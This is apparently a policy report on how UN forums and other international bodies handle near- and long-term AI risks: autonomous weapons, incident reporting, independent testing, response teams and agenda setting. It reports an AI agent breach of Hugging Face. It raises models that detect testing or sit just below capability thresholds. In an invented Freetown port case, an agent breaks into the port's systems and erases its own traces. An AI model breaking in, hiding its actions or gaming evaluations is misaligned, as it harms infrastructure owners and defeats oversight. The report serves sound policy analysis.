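These are all short-term risks caused by people. UNIDIR's account of the AI discussion does not mention loss of control. On 21 July, while delegates in New York were discussing threats, OpenAI confirmed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. But few governments could have changed their speeches that quickly, so the omission is weak evidence that they thought the subject unimportant.

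Delegates did look further ahead on quantum computing. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, and several states asked for plans to move to methods that would resist it. Malaysia is preparing such a plan for its critical infrastructure. The forum can therefore discuss a danger before it has harmed anyone. It helps that governments know they would have to replace the vulnerable encryption, whereas no remedy for a misaligned AI agent is as widely accepted.

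### The group on emerging threats

Besides the yearly plenary, the Global Mechanism has two thematic groups for more practical work. Australia and Egypt lead the discussions in one group, which deals with emerging ICT threats and how technological developments affect critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the other, which deals with the basic capacities countries need to protect that infrastructure.

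The groups' first meetings are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*. Both groups will start with the protection of critical infrastructure. Under this theme, a delegation could bring up the risk of an AI agent shutting down a power grid, but would find it harder to bring up the risk of an agent copying itself between data centres without damaging anything.

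States have already adopted the provisional agenda for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries. The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases and a review conference, and states set up the two groups for the whole first cycle. A government that wants to discuss autonomous AI before the review conference will therefore have to fit it under an existing agenda item.

Delegates can also draw on outside knowledge, since López has arranged a pool of experts and sent out guiding questions. But governments may object to the accreditation of particular organisations, and some did. The Royal Institute of International Affairs, a British think tank, was among the organisations that protested. Canada, Norway and Italy also raised the matter. Supporters say the objections follow the agreed rules and help keep the talks from becoming politicised. The objections could deprive discussions of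 AI of much expertise, since most of the people who understand frontier models work outside governments.

### Why delegates concentrate on present threats

One reason is the consensus rule, since states agree most easily on dangers they all already face. Ransomware has hit hospitals in rich and poor countries alike, and speakers at the plenary recalled attacks in Ireland in 2021 and Tonga in 2023. Loss of control has no comparable victims, and a government whose companies build frontier AI may suspect that discussing it will lead to demands to regulate those companies.

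Many delegations also prefer to apply existing agreements before adding to them. At the organisational session in March 2026, most speakers wanted the Mechanism to concentrate on implementing the existing framework, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. In July, Australia similarly asked for discussions that were "current, evidence-based" and connected to practical implementation (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, *Australian Statement on Existing and Potential Threats*, 2026). This is a sensible way to use a few hours, but it disadvantages any risk for which the evidence will come late.

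The framework deals with the conduct of states. One of its 11 voluntary norms is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with ICTs. If an American company's AI agent broke into a bank in Kenya without anyone's instructions, Kenya might ask the United States to stop it, but the norm would fit the case poorly. The US government may not have known about the agent, and the company may not find out for months. An internationally wrongful act must also breach a state's obligations, and no state ordered the break-in.

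At the plenary, delegates complained that the lines between governments, criminals and politically motivated hackers were blurring, and that states used such groups to deny their own involvement in attacks. A government that had sent an AI agent into a rival's network might likewise say that the agent had acted on its own. Investigators would then have to look for evidence of the agent's instructions as well as its origin. Delegations worried about state-sponsored attacks therefore have their own reason to study how agents misbehave.

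Finally, some delegations think AI should be left to other forums. Several speakers in July warned against duplicating the UN's work on the impact and governance of AI. Access Now agreed, and wanted the Mechanism to concentrate on what only it could contribute. The warning is reasonable, because small missions gain nothing from hearing the same debate twice. But leaving AI to other forums works only if one of them deals with its effect on security between states, and the General Assembly has limited the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military matters.

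### Russia's priorities and those of other states

Russia, by contrast, sees the greatest threat as the use of ICTs to undermine states' sovereignty, violate their territorial integrity and interfere in their internal affairs, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026). This threat includes online speech as well as attacks on computers. Interference would include deepfakes of politicians, which many Western governments also fear, but it might also include foreign support for an opposition movement.

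NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), published by a Russian association for information security, stresses two of the Russian delegation's demands: legally binding agreements, and improvements to the directory of contact points through which governments can reach one another. Most other speakers in March preferred to carry out the voluntary framework. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that Russia also criticized the procedure that led to López's election, though it did not block it. In July, Nicaragua and Venezuela similarly argued that all member states, not the chair, should choose the leaders of the thematic groups.

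Time horizons play almost no part in these disputes. Russia, the EU and most developing countries all start with harms that are already happening. They disagree about whether a hostile news story should count as a threat alongside ransomware, and about whether states need a treaty. Governments have argued about these two questions for more than 25 years, and a delegation that wanted to discuss loss of control over AI would have to persuade them to add a third.

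*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* raises a more general doubt about what such talks can achieve. States agreed on norms for cyberspace a decade ago, but progress has since become very slow, and those who break the norms rarely face consequences. The article concludes that UN efforts will have little effect as long as the main AI powers do not want their capabilities constrained. This applies equally to present and future threats, so it gives no reason to prioritize one time horizon over another.

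### Military AI in the General Assembly and at the REAIM summits

The General Assembly can act on military AI by majority vote. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. States affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on its opportunities and dangers. They asked him to concentrate on areas other than autonomous weapons, which the CCW was already discussing. That left many other uses, including AI that analyses intelligence, plans operations or advises commanders.

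A year later, the Assembly adopted a resolution on a more extreme danger, the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. A majority was enough to pass it, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it and did not agree to change anything.

The Netherlands and South Korea had already been working on the subject outside the UN, through summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). They convened the first in The Hague in February 2023. In a statement that year, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited the summit as a sign that governments were interested in political action on autonomous weapons. The later summits took place in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

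Support from the largest military powers shrank over the three meetings. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action in The Hague. China did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul, which asked states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, but the United States and China did not.

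Later the same month, both powers endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on access to civilian AI. Under the REAIM texts, by contrast, governments would accept limits on how their own armies use AI. Governments evidently find it easier to agree on access to AI than on limits to its military use.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

When the CCW talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, most people thought of these as weapons of the future. Before the review conference of November 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) described them as "no longer a distant threat". Armed conflicts and an arms race had accelerated their development and use while diplomats were still discussing what to do about them.

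States had several chances to speed up the talks. At the review conference of December 2021, they agreed to continue their discussions but not to open treaty negotiations, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). In 2023 they gave the expert group three more years and told it to adopt its report by consensus. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that this tied the convention to a "low level of ambition" until 2026.

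Procedural disputes took up some of the lost time. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will recalled in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* that states had refused to confirm the rules of procedure, blocked observers from participating and insisted on meeting informally. For a while, organisers struggled to find a delegation willing to preside over the 2026 conference.

The experts nevertheless produced a text. By August 2026, the chair's draft report contained 22 paragraphs of elements for an instrument. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross said that these elements captured much of the discussion and showed where governments' positions had converged. When the review conference opened on 16 November, delegates therefore had a basis for negotiations but had not agreed to hold them.

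Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that these states and most other participants thought the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets. Russia replied that humanitarian law already covers such weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. These positions are all about law and do not depend on when the danger will arrive.

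The conference negotiated into the night and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" its instrument, and states will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a significant step forward, since the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

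The treaty's opponents were far outnumbered, though sources differ on how firm its support was. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, while Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 parties, so the treaty's supporters would probably have won in a forum that decided by majority.

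This history suggests that governments do not always act once a danger becomes visible. By November 2026, states had a draft text, armies were using increasingly autonomous weapons in wars, and a large majority of states favoured rules, but some powerful governments still opposed a mandate to negotiate. Late evidence may explain why states have done little about loss of control, but it cannot explain the delay over autonomous weapons.

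Delegates in the CCW constantly discuss human control, but in a narrower sense than people who fear a misaligned AI do. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. It warns that users of autonomous weapons will often not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Such a weapon can kill the wrong people even if it works as designed and has no goals of its own. Nothing in the talks obliges states to consider what would happen if a weapon did have its own goals.

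### The Security Council in September and November 2026

The Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023. On 23 September 2026, France convened a meeting where the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue) spoke. Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei thought that badly managed AI could endanger humanity.

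Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and dealing with misuse and loss of control. Both executives also wanted to prevent any one company or country from concentrating the power of AI. The meeting thus dealt with a mid-term risk as well as long-term ones, and the speakers ran companies that contribute to both.

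Governments drew opposite conclusions from these warnings. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the companies were telling states "in stark terms" that companies could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and he agreed. He promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20 group of large economies when Britain leads it in 2027. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment with the beginning of the atomic age. Kratsios, who spoke for the United States against global governance, added that worries about control were no reason to pause development.

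China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke mainly about countries' freedom to choose their technology. He warned against cliques that would force countries to take sides, criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony", and recommended open-source models. Such models would help countries that fear exclusion, but nobody can recall them after their release.

The Council met again on 24 November for an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres named three dangers to peace, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) sets out:

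- AI on the battlefield, where algorithms increasingly influence whom armies target, and where states might connect AI to the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons;
- falsehoods that AI helps to spread, because parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace;
- an uncontrolled race between companies and between states, which concentrates power in a few hands and creates conflict over energy, water and minerals.

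Targeting and falsehoods are short-term risks, and the concentration of power is a mid-term one. A nuclear war that began with an AI error would be as catastrophic as anything people associate with the long term. Guterres called this risk "a recipe for catastrophe" and insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. A present-day model in an early-warning system could start a nuclear war if it mistook a harmless event for an attack and officers with a few minutes to decide trusted it.

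Loss of control over frontier AI was not one of the three, although Guterres had called runaway AI an existential threat two months earlier. He described the race, rather than the systems, as uncontrolled. He asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and shared methods of evaluating them, but referred that work to the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. In the Council he concentrated on war, the subject its members have the authority to deal with.

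That authority is of limited use here because China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto the Council's decisions. Judging by Kratsios's speech, the United States would probably veto any resolution to set up an international inspector. The debates are more useful for drawing attention to a subject than for reaching a decision on it.

### UNIDIR's attempt to cover several kinds of risk

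Guterres's list was political, and he did not claim it was complete. In *AI and International Security* (2023), UNIDIR researcher Puscas tried to draw up a more systematic list for diplomats. She noted that specialists were each studying the risks in their own field, and that states had no common framework showing how these risks were connected. She wanted to provide one as the basis for later work on confidence-building measures.

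Puscas divided the risks into two clusters, one for weaknesses in AI technology and its users, and the other for AI's effects on global security.

| Cluster | Category | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology | Safety | A system fails without anyone intending it, for example because its designers specified its task badly or it breaks down in unfamiliar conditions |
| AI technology | Cybersecurity | Attackers steal a system's data, corrupt what it learns or put it out of action |
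| AI technology | Human–machine interaction | Users trust a system too much or too little |
| Global security | Miscalculation | A faulty forecast or intelligence summary leads a government to misjudge another state |
| Global security | Escalation | AI makes a conflict more intense, whether or not anyone meant it to |
| Global security | Proliferation | AI helps people obtain new weapons, including weapons of mass destruction |

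The categories are meant to be read together, because Puscas expected problems in one to cause problems in another. For example, an army might train a system to recognise missile launches and then use it in weather that was missing from its training data. If the system reports a launch that did not happen, that is a safety failure. If the officers on duty have learned to trust the system and do not check the report, that is a failure of human–machine interaction. Their government might then conclude that a neighbour has attacked and put its forces on alert, and the neighbour might respond by doing the same. A delegate who knew only about software testing, or only about military doctrine, would miss part of the problem.

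This scheme does not sort risks by time. A small malfunction in a present system can lead, through a chain of events, to an accidental nuclear war, so a diplomat who uses the taxonomy does not need to decide which of them is "long-term". Puscas mentions other ways to sort the risks. In 2020 the research organisation RAND distinguished ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks of military AI. A British scheme from 2023 sorted risks by stage in an AI system's life, from design to its longer-term spread through society.

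Puscas counted only risks that could increase the danger of armed conflict or worsen relations between states, so she left out much of what concerns the civilian forums, such as job losses and biased hiring programs. She also did not rank the risks, because the report was not meant to set priorities. She left that to the governments and experts who would later discuss confidence-building measures. A delegation with one speaking slot would still have to choose which risk to raise, and it could look for the point where a chain of failures is easiest to break.

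Loss of control fits only partly into Puscas's scheme. Researchers suspect that badly specified tasks are one way it could happen. But Puscas wrote before AI agents could carry out long operations on their own, and most of the global dangers in her scheme come from governments or armed groups using AI. A system that conceals its actions from the people who run it would need a separate entry.

### What falls between the mandates

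The taxonomy can include both civilian and military risks, but no standing forum has the task of discussing them together. Stop Killer Robots complained in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* that states readily consider protection against AI in civilian life while giving their armies "free rein". A less noticed gap is that the security forums deal with what states do to one another and say little about powerful AI systems that no state directs.

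Four invented cases show where the gaps are.

| Case | Where states could raise it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An army's autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people | CCW talks | States have not agreed on specific rules |
| A state's AI agent spreads from one foreign network to many others | Global Mechanism | The victims must find out which state sent it |
| An army's AI adviser gives commanders a false warning | First Committee, REAIM | Resolutions and declarations do not bind anyone |
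| A company's AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital without instructions | Global Dialogue, Global Mechanism | One leaves out military matters, and the other's norms concern states |

In the first three cases, other governments at least have a government to complain about, because a state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. It could hardly escape this responsibility by blaming its software. A state would probably also be responsible for a military agent that its own commanders could no longer stop, so other governments would know whom to address. However, the civilian experts who have studied misaligned agents most closely would have no formal part in the discussion.

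The hospital attack is harder to assign to one forum because each has a mandate for only part of the danger. In the Global Dialogue, delegates could ask whether the model was safe to release, but not whether the victim's government might treat the break-in as a hostile act. In the Global Mechanism, they could describe the attack as a threat, but could point to few agreed duties that the developer's home state had clearly broken. If the victim's government suspected a foreign army, it might retaliate before anyone had established that the agent was acting alone.

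Some people think the existing mandates are wide enough. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that states can apply the present norms to AI without renegotiating them, as long as the norms concern behaviour and intent. That works well for ransomware that a criminal has written with AI, but not for an agent that nobody directed, because its behaviour is clear but there is no intent to connect it to a state.

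The Security Council's wider mandate covers both halves of the problem, but the Council discusses it only when a member raises it, as France did in September. The group on emerging threats offers a more regular chance to do so. A hospital is critical infrastructure no matter who or what attacks it, so the group's delegates could discuss how to limit the damage from an attack before they know who was responsible.

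## Which measures serve several horizons at once

A port whose computers stop working needs help whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign army or an AI agent acting alone. The same measure can therefore prepare states for some present and future risks, and with each such measure they have to choose between horizons less often. The table compares six candidate measures.

| Measure | Short-term risks | Mid-term risks | Long-term risks |
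|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which attacks and failures recur | Can reveal how many countries depend on one supplier | Records near misses, such as agents evading controls |
| Independent testing | Finds unsafe answers and security flaws | Makes states less dependent on companies' own claims | Looks for dangerous abilities before release |
| Contact directories | Speed up help during an attack | Little effect | Make it less likely that a state mistakes a runaway agent for a foreign attack |
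| Emergency response teams | Restore services | Little effect | Limit the damage from agents weak enough to contain |
| Capability thresholds | Help mainly with AI-assisted cyberattacks | Little effect | Bring states together before harm occurs |
| Scenario exercises | Rehearse familiar attacks | Can rehearse the loss of a foreign supplier | Rehearse loss of control |

### Incident reporting

In an incident reporting system, a company or a victim tells an authority what went wrong, and the authority looks for patterns and warns others. Guterres asked at Bridgetown for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua. Reports of actual harm are most useful against fraud and cyberattacks, which happen often. Near misses matter more for catastrophic risks, because states may get no chance to learn from the catastrophe itself.

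The hard part is deciding which incidents people must report. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) devised eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases needed coordination between countries, including cyber-espionage by a state and a flood of non-consensual deepfakes. Two needed only an alert, one of them a case of misalignment in an autonomous agent. The criteria excluded the other three, among them an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case of military targeting, which fell outside the scope of existing rules. The results help explain why a real system might miss an incident, but they do not indicate how often this would happen, because the researchers designed the criteria and chose the cases themselves.

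Many rules require reporting only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or property damage. By then, the thieves could have copied the weights many times. The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. The researchers' equivalent list for AI consists of help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights, and a developer losing control of its model.

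Another weakness is that authorities usually judge incidents one at a time. At the peak of the deepfake case, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions together would rate 4 or 5. EU rules already require financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

Someone also has to notice the incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, who observed that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalists, social media and lawsuits. Developers, who understand the models, rarely see their effects on people. The firms that deploy the models see those effects but lack the technical knowledge, and confidentiality clauses typically stop the two from sharing what they know.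 Companies' own promises also vary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes formal response plans at OpenAI but found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

### Independent testing

Testers from outside a company can look for problems in a model before they cause harm. They might ask the model to break into a practice network, try to bypass its safeguards, and tell it to stop halfway through a task. Testing its hacking skill serves two horizons, because criminals could exploit that skill today and a misaligned agent could use it later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers both risks. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists the code's four areas as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

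Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, want companies to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Governments may struggle to agree on those thresholds because they define danger differently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts rights violations, environmental harm and disruption to infrastructure.

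Tests are less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested, and their results soon go out of date. Governments also need staff who can work out what the results mean for policy. Experts at a Washington meeting in July 2025 called this "translation capacity", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). They feared that even the US government's testing centre had too few people and resources. A small state could share a laboratory with its neighbours or rely on a larger country's test results, but those tests may not have covered the small state's languages.

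### Contact points and emergency response teams

The Global Mechanism already has a directory of contact points for ICT incidents. If an AI agent seems to be attacking from a neighbour's territory, a call gives the neighbour a chance to deny having sent it, and to help, before anyone retaliates. The same call is useful in an ordinary cyberattack. But the directory connects governments, and a company may be the only party able to switch the agent off. Each government would therefore need emergency contacts at the AI companies in its own country.

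Computer security incident response teams find intruders, isolate infected machines, restore services and warn other possible victims. Much of this work is the same whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, so a country's spending on a team is unlikely to be wasted if forecasts about AI are wrong.

Few poor countries have such teams. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), high-income countries host more than 500 teams, while six low-income countries have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global network. Gill's comparison of 500 teams with six simplified this passage, in which the six are countries rather than teams. Other low-income countries may have teams outside FIRST. The figures come from a 2024 World Bank publication, apparently *Digital First Responders* by de Salins and Collett.

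The gap is large on other counts too. According to FIRST figures published by the World Bank (2025), only 5 of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and 10 of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa had at least one working team in 2024, or fewer than one in three overall. The number is growing. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic among the results of the Bank's work.

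AI can also cut the time attackers need to find an unknown software flaw and write code to exploit it from days to as little as a few minutes, according to the World Bank. A new team may know a lot about networks but very little about how AI models fail, and it cannot stop a model that runs in another country.

### Capability thresholds and exercises

Companies already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Twelve had published safety policies for frontier AI by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typical thresholds concern a model's ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, copy itself without help or automate AI research. States could adopt similar thresholds and agree to meet within, say, a week of a model crossing one. Governments that expect such a model in 2027 could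 sign the same agreement as those that expect it in 2040, because a test result, rather than a date, would trigger the meeting.

The right threshold is difficult to set. Suppose testers examine 40 models a year and wrongly flag 5% of them. States would hold two needless meetings a year, and ministers might stop coming. A higher threshold would raise fewer false alarms but could miss a dangerous model. Companies would also have a reason to make their models score just below the threshold. Even when states do meet, the developer's home government could block a decision under a consensus rule.

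Exercises cost less and require no agreement on thresholds. Officials receive fictional reports over a few hours and must decide whom to call, what to shut down and what to tell the public. One scenario can cover every horizon, for example by opening with an ordinary ransomware attack, continuing with a foreign cloud company cutting off its services, and ending with evidence that an AI agent is acting on its own. The Federation of American Scientists suggests adding agent-driven scenarios to existing exercises and writing crisis playbooks, because officials designed their current response plans for slower attacks by people.

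Nobody has to correct the faults an exercise reveals. The 2025 exercises on loss of control, for example, did not prevent the Hugging Face breach in 2026. Staff also change jobs, so a ministry that holds one exercise and files the report will soon lose most of what it learned.

### One incident from detection to response

Suppose a German freight company uses an AI agent built on a Californian developer's model. Its containers are waiting in the port of Freetown, in Sierra Leone. To move them up the queue, the agent breaks into the port's computers and then deletes the port's record of what it did. The cranes stop, but nobody gets hurt. If the system works well, the response might go like this:

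1. **Detection, first hour.** Port staff notice that the cranes have stopped and call Sierra Leone's national response team.
2. **Containment, hour 4.** The team disconnects the crane system, copies the surviving records and helps the port to work on paper.
3. **Notification, hour 10.** The records point to a server in Germany. Sierra Leone's government finds its German counterpart in the directory and calls. German officials trace the server to the freight company, whose staff say they never told the agent to break in.
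4. **Shutdown, hour 16.** The company stops the agent and informs the developer, which searches its own records and finds that similar agents have entered two other ports.
5. **Warning, day 2.** Response teams send technical details to their counterparts abroad, so that other ports can check their systems.
6. **Learning, the following months.** Testers add the case to the tests that new models must pass, and governments use it in an exercise.

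During the first ten hours, the team in Freetown does not need to know whether this is a short-term or a long-term risk.

The developer's legal duties are less clear. According to METR, California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 gives them 72 hours. But the developer might not have to report this incident at all if the damage was minor. Gomez and colleagues write that only one trigger in the Californian law does not require confirmed harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but this agent deceived the port. Even if the developer did report to an American authority, Sierra Leone might not learn what had gone wrong.

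Compensation could take far longer than the repairs. The freight company could blame the model, the developer could blame how the company had set up the agent, and both could blame the port's weak security. Experts at The Future Society's meeting thought it nearly impossible for a victim to prove negligence when harm results from the combined decisions of several firms.

### Cyber policy as a model for AI

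Much of this response relies on arrangements that governments and technical experts built for cybersecurity. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Peace Forum, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) consider cyber policy a better model for AI than aviation or nuclear energy, partly because AI and cyber technology both change quickly. They credit years of UN and regional talks with building some trust, even between rivals, and see particular promise in small groups with a practical task. The International Counter Ransomware Initiative, for example, has 68 members that help one another during attacks. INTERPOL's cyber centre has sent more than 800 reports to police in over 150 countries since 2017. These figures do not show how many attacks the work prevented.

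Rice and Lindsey Curtet also propose a five-step test for deciding whether an AI-driven cyber risk needs a new international framework. Officials would:

1. check whether an existing cyber framework covers the risk;
2. assess how well its measures work;
3. identify the gaps;
4. compare the cost of adapting the old framework with that of creating a new one;
5. choose between them.

For the attack in Freetown, existing contact points and response teams would cover most of the emergency. The main gap is that the developer has no clear duty to tell foreign victims what it knows. States could fill that gap with a reporting agreement, which would be much cheaper for small missions than a new forum.

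The comparison with cyber policy does not hold for intent. After a cyberattack, governments try to find out who ordered it, but nobody ordered the attack on Freetown. Rice and Lindsey Curtet foresaw this problem and wrote that autonomous agents would require urgent work to define responsible behaviour when harm is unintended. Overall, though, they thought in February 2025 that AI was unlikely to change the basic nature of cyber risks in the short term, so they preferred to adapt existing frameworks. By July 2025, experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists had seen AI systems circumvent safeguards only in controlled experiments. The Hugging Face breach came a year later, so governments now have more reason to change the cyber tools before relying on them.

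Cyber policy has also had mixed results in its own field, where progress is slow and enforcement is weak. Rice and Lindsey Curtet add that long negotiations favour governments that can afford to keep experts at the talks for years. If states copied the whole model, they would copy these faults too. They would do better to borrow the technical networks, because response teams can exchange warnings while diplomats are still negotiating.

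### Harms these measures barely touch

All six measures work best for events that begin at a particular moment, or for dangerous abilities that testers can look for. They do much less to address harms that build up slowly or that arise when AI works as its owner intended.

Job loss is the clearest example. Generative AI puts 14.2% of existing jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). No response team can restore these jobs once they are lost. At The Future Society's meeting, some experts saw rapid job losses as a harm that companies should report, while others saw them as the normal result of a system working as intended. Even if companies reported them, governments would still have to decide how much to spend on retraining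 and unemployment benefits.

Discrimination is hard to report for a different reason. A rejected job applicant rarely knows how a hiring program treated other applicants, and each rejection looks minor by itself. The EU's AI Act treats violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but Gomez and colleagues argue that a developer cannot apply this rule until someone has listed the relevant rights and explained how a violation would show up in the developer's data.

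They suggest another method for continuous harms, which they call "standing conditions". OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm that went off whenever such users existed would never stop. Banks have the same problem with fraud, so they set a tolerable level of loss and investigate when losses rise above it. AI companies could similarly report a sudden rise in the share of users at risk. Regulators might watch rejection rates or job losses in the same way, but someone would have to make the political choice of how much harm to tolerate.

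Concentration of power may be the hardest of these harms to address, because a model can pass every safety test and still make its owner too powerful. Testing might strengthen the largest companies if smaller competitors could not afford it. Competition law and public investment in computing are more direct remedies, but each would need separate time on an agenda.

### Dividing the agenda

The simplest way for states to divide the remaining time is to give each horizon a fixed share, perhaps a third of a forum's hours. This would protect time for mid-term risks, which most summit texts have left out. But governments would first have to agree on which horizon each risk belongs to. Delegates might also have to use up the hours allotted to one horizon before they could turn to an emergency in another.

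Separate tracks let specialists work on their own subjects. The Bridgetown summit had a roundtable on access, inclusion and languages, according to UN News, so these subjects did not have to compete with loss of control for the same speaking slots. The main objection is that small delegations cannot follow many tracks, especially when meetings overlap. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a trust fund to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups take part. The fund would pay for travel and perhaps for staff, but it would not create experts in countries that have few. Separate tracks also make it easier to miss connections between risks.

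With periodic review, states would set priorities for a limited time and then look at the evidence again. Rice and Lindsey Curtet recommend mandatory reviews and sunset clauses for AI rules, and an agenda could work the same way, with each item expiring unless states renewed it. In a forum that works by consensus, however, a single government could end discussion of a risk by refusing to renew the item. If items instead stayed until everyone agreed to drop them, one government could keep an outdated item on the agenda. Even annual reviews may come too late if AI's abilities keep growing at their current pace.

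States could respond faster by agreeing on triggers, so that a serious incident or a dangerous test result automatically moves a subject to the top of the agenda. Triggers suit sudden dangers much better than slow ones. Job losses and discrimination might never set one off, however much harm they did. Governments could also dispute whether an incident was serious enough, and an emergency meeting at a week's notice would be hardest on the smallest missions.

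A forum could combine these methods by keeping a single track, guaranteeing each main subject a short minimum time, and dividing the remaining time each year after the Scientific Panel reports. When a trigger is met, the forum could use part of a scheduled meeting instead of adding a new one. A delegation of three could follow such a forum more easily than it could follow several specialised groups, though governments would still have to bargain over the minimum times.
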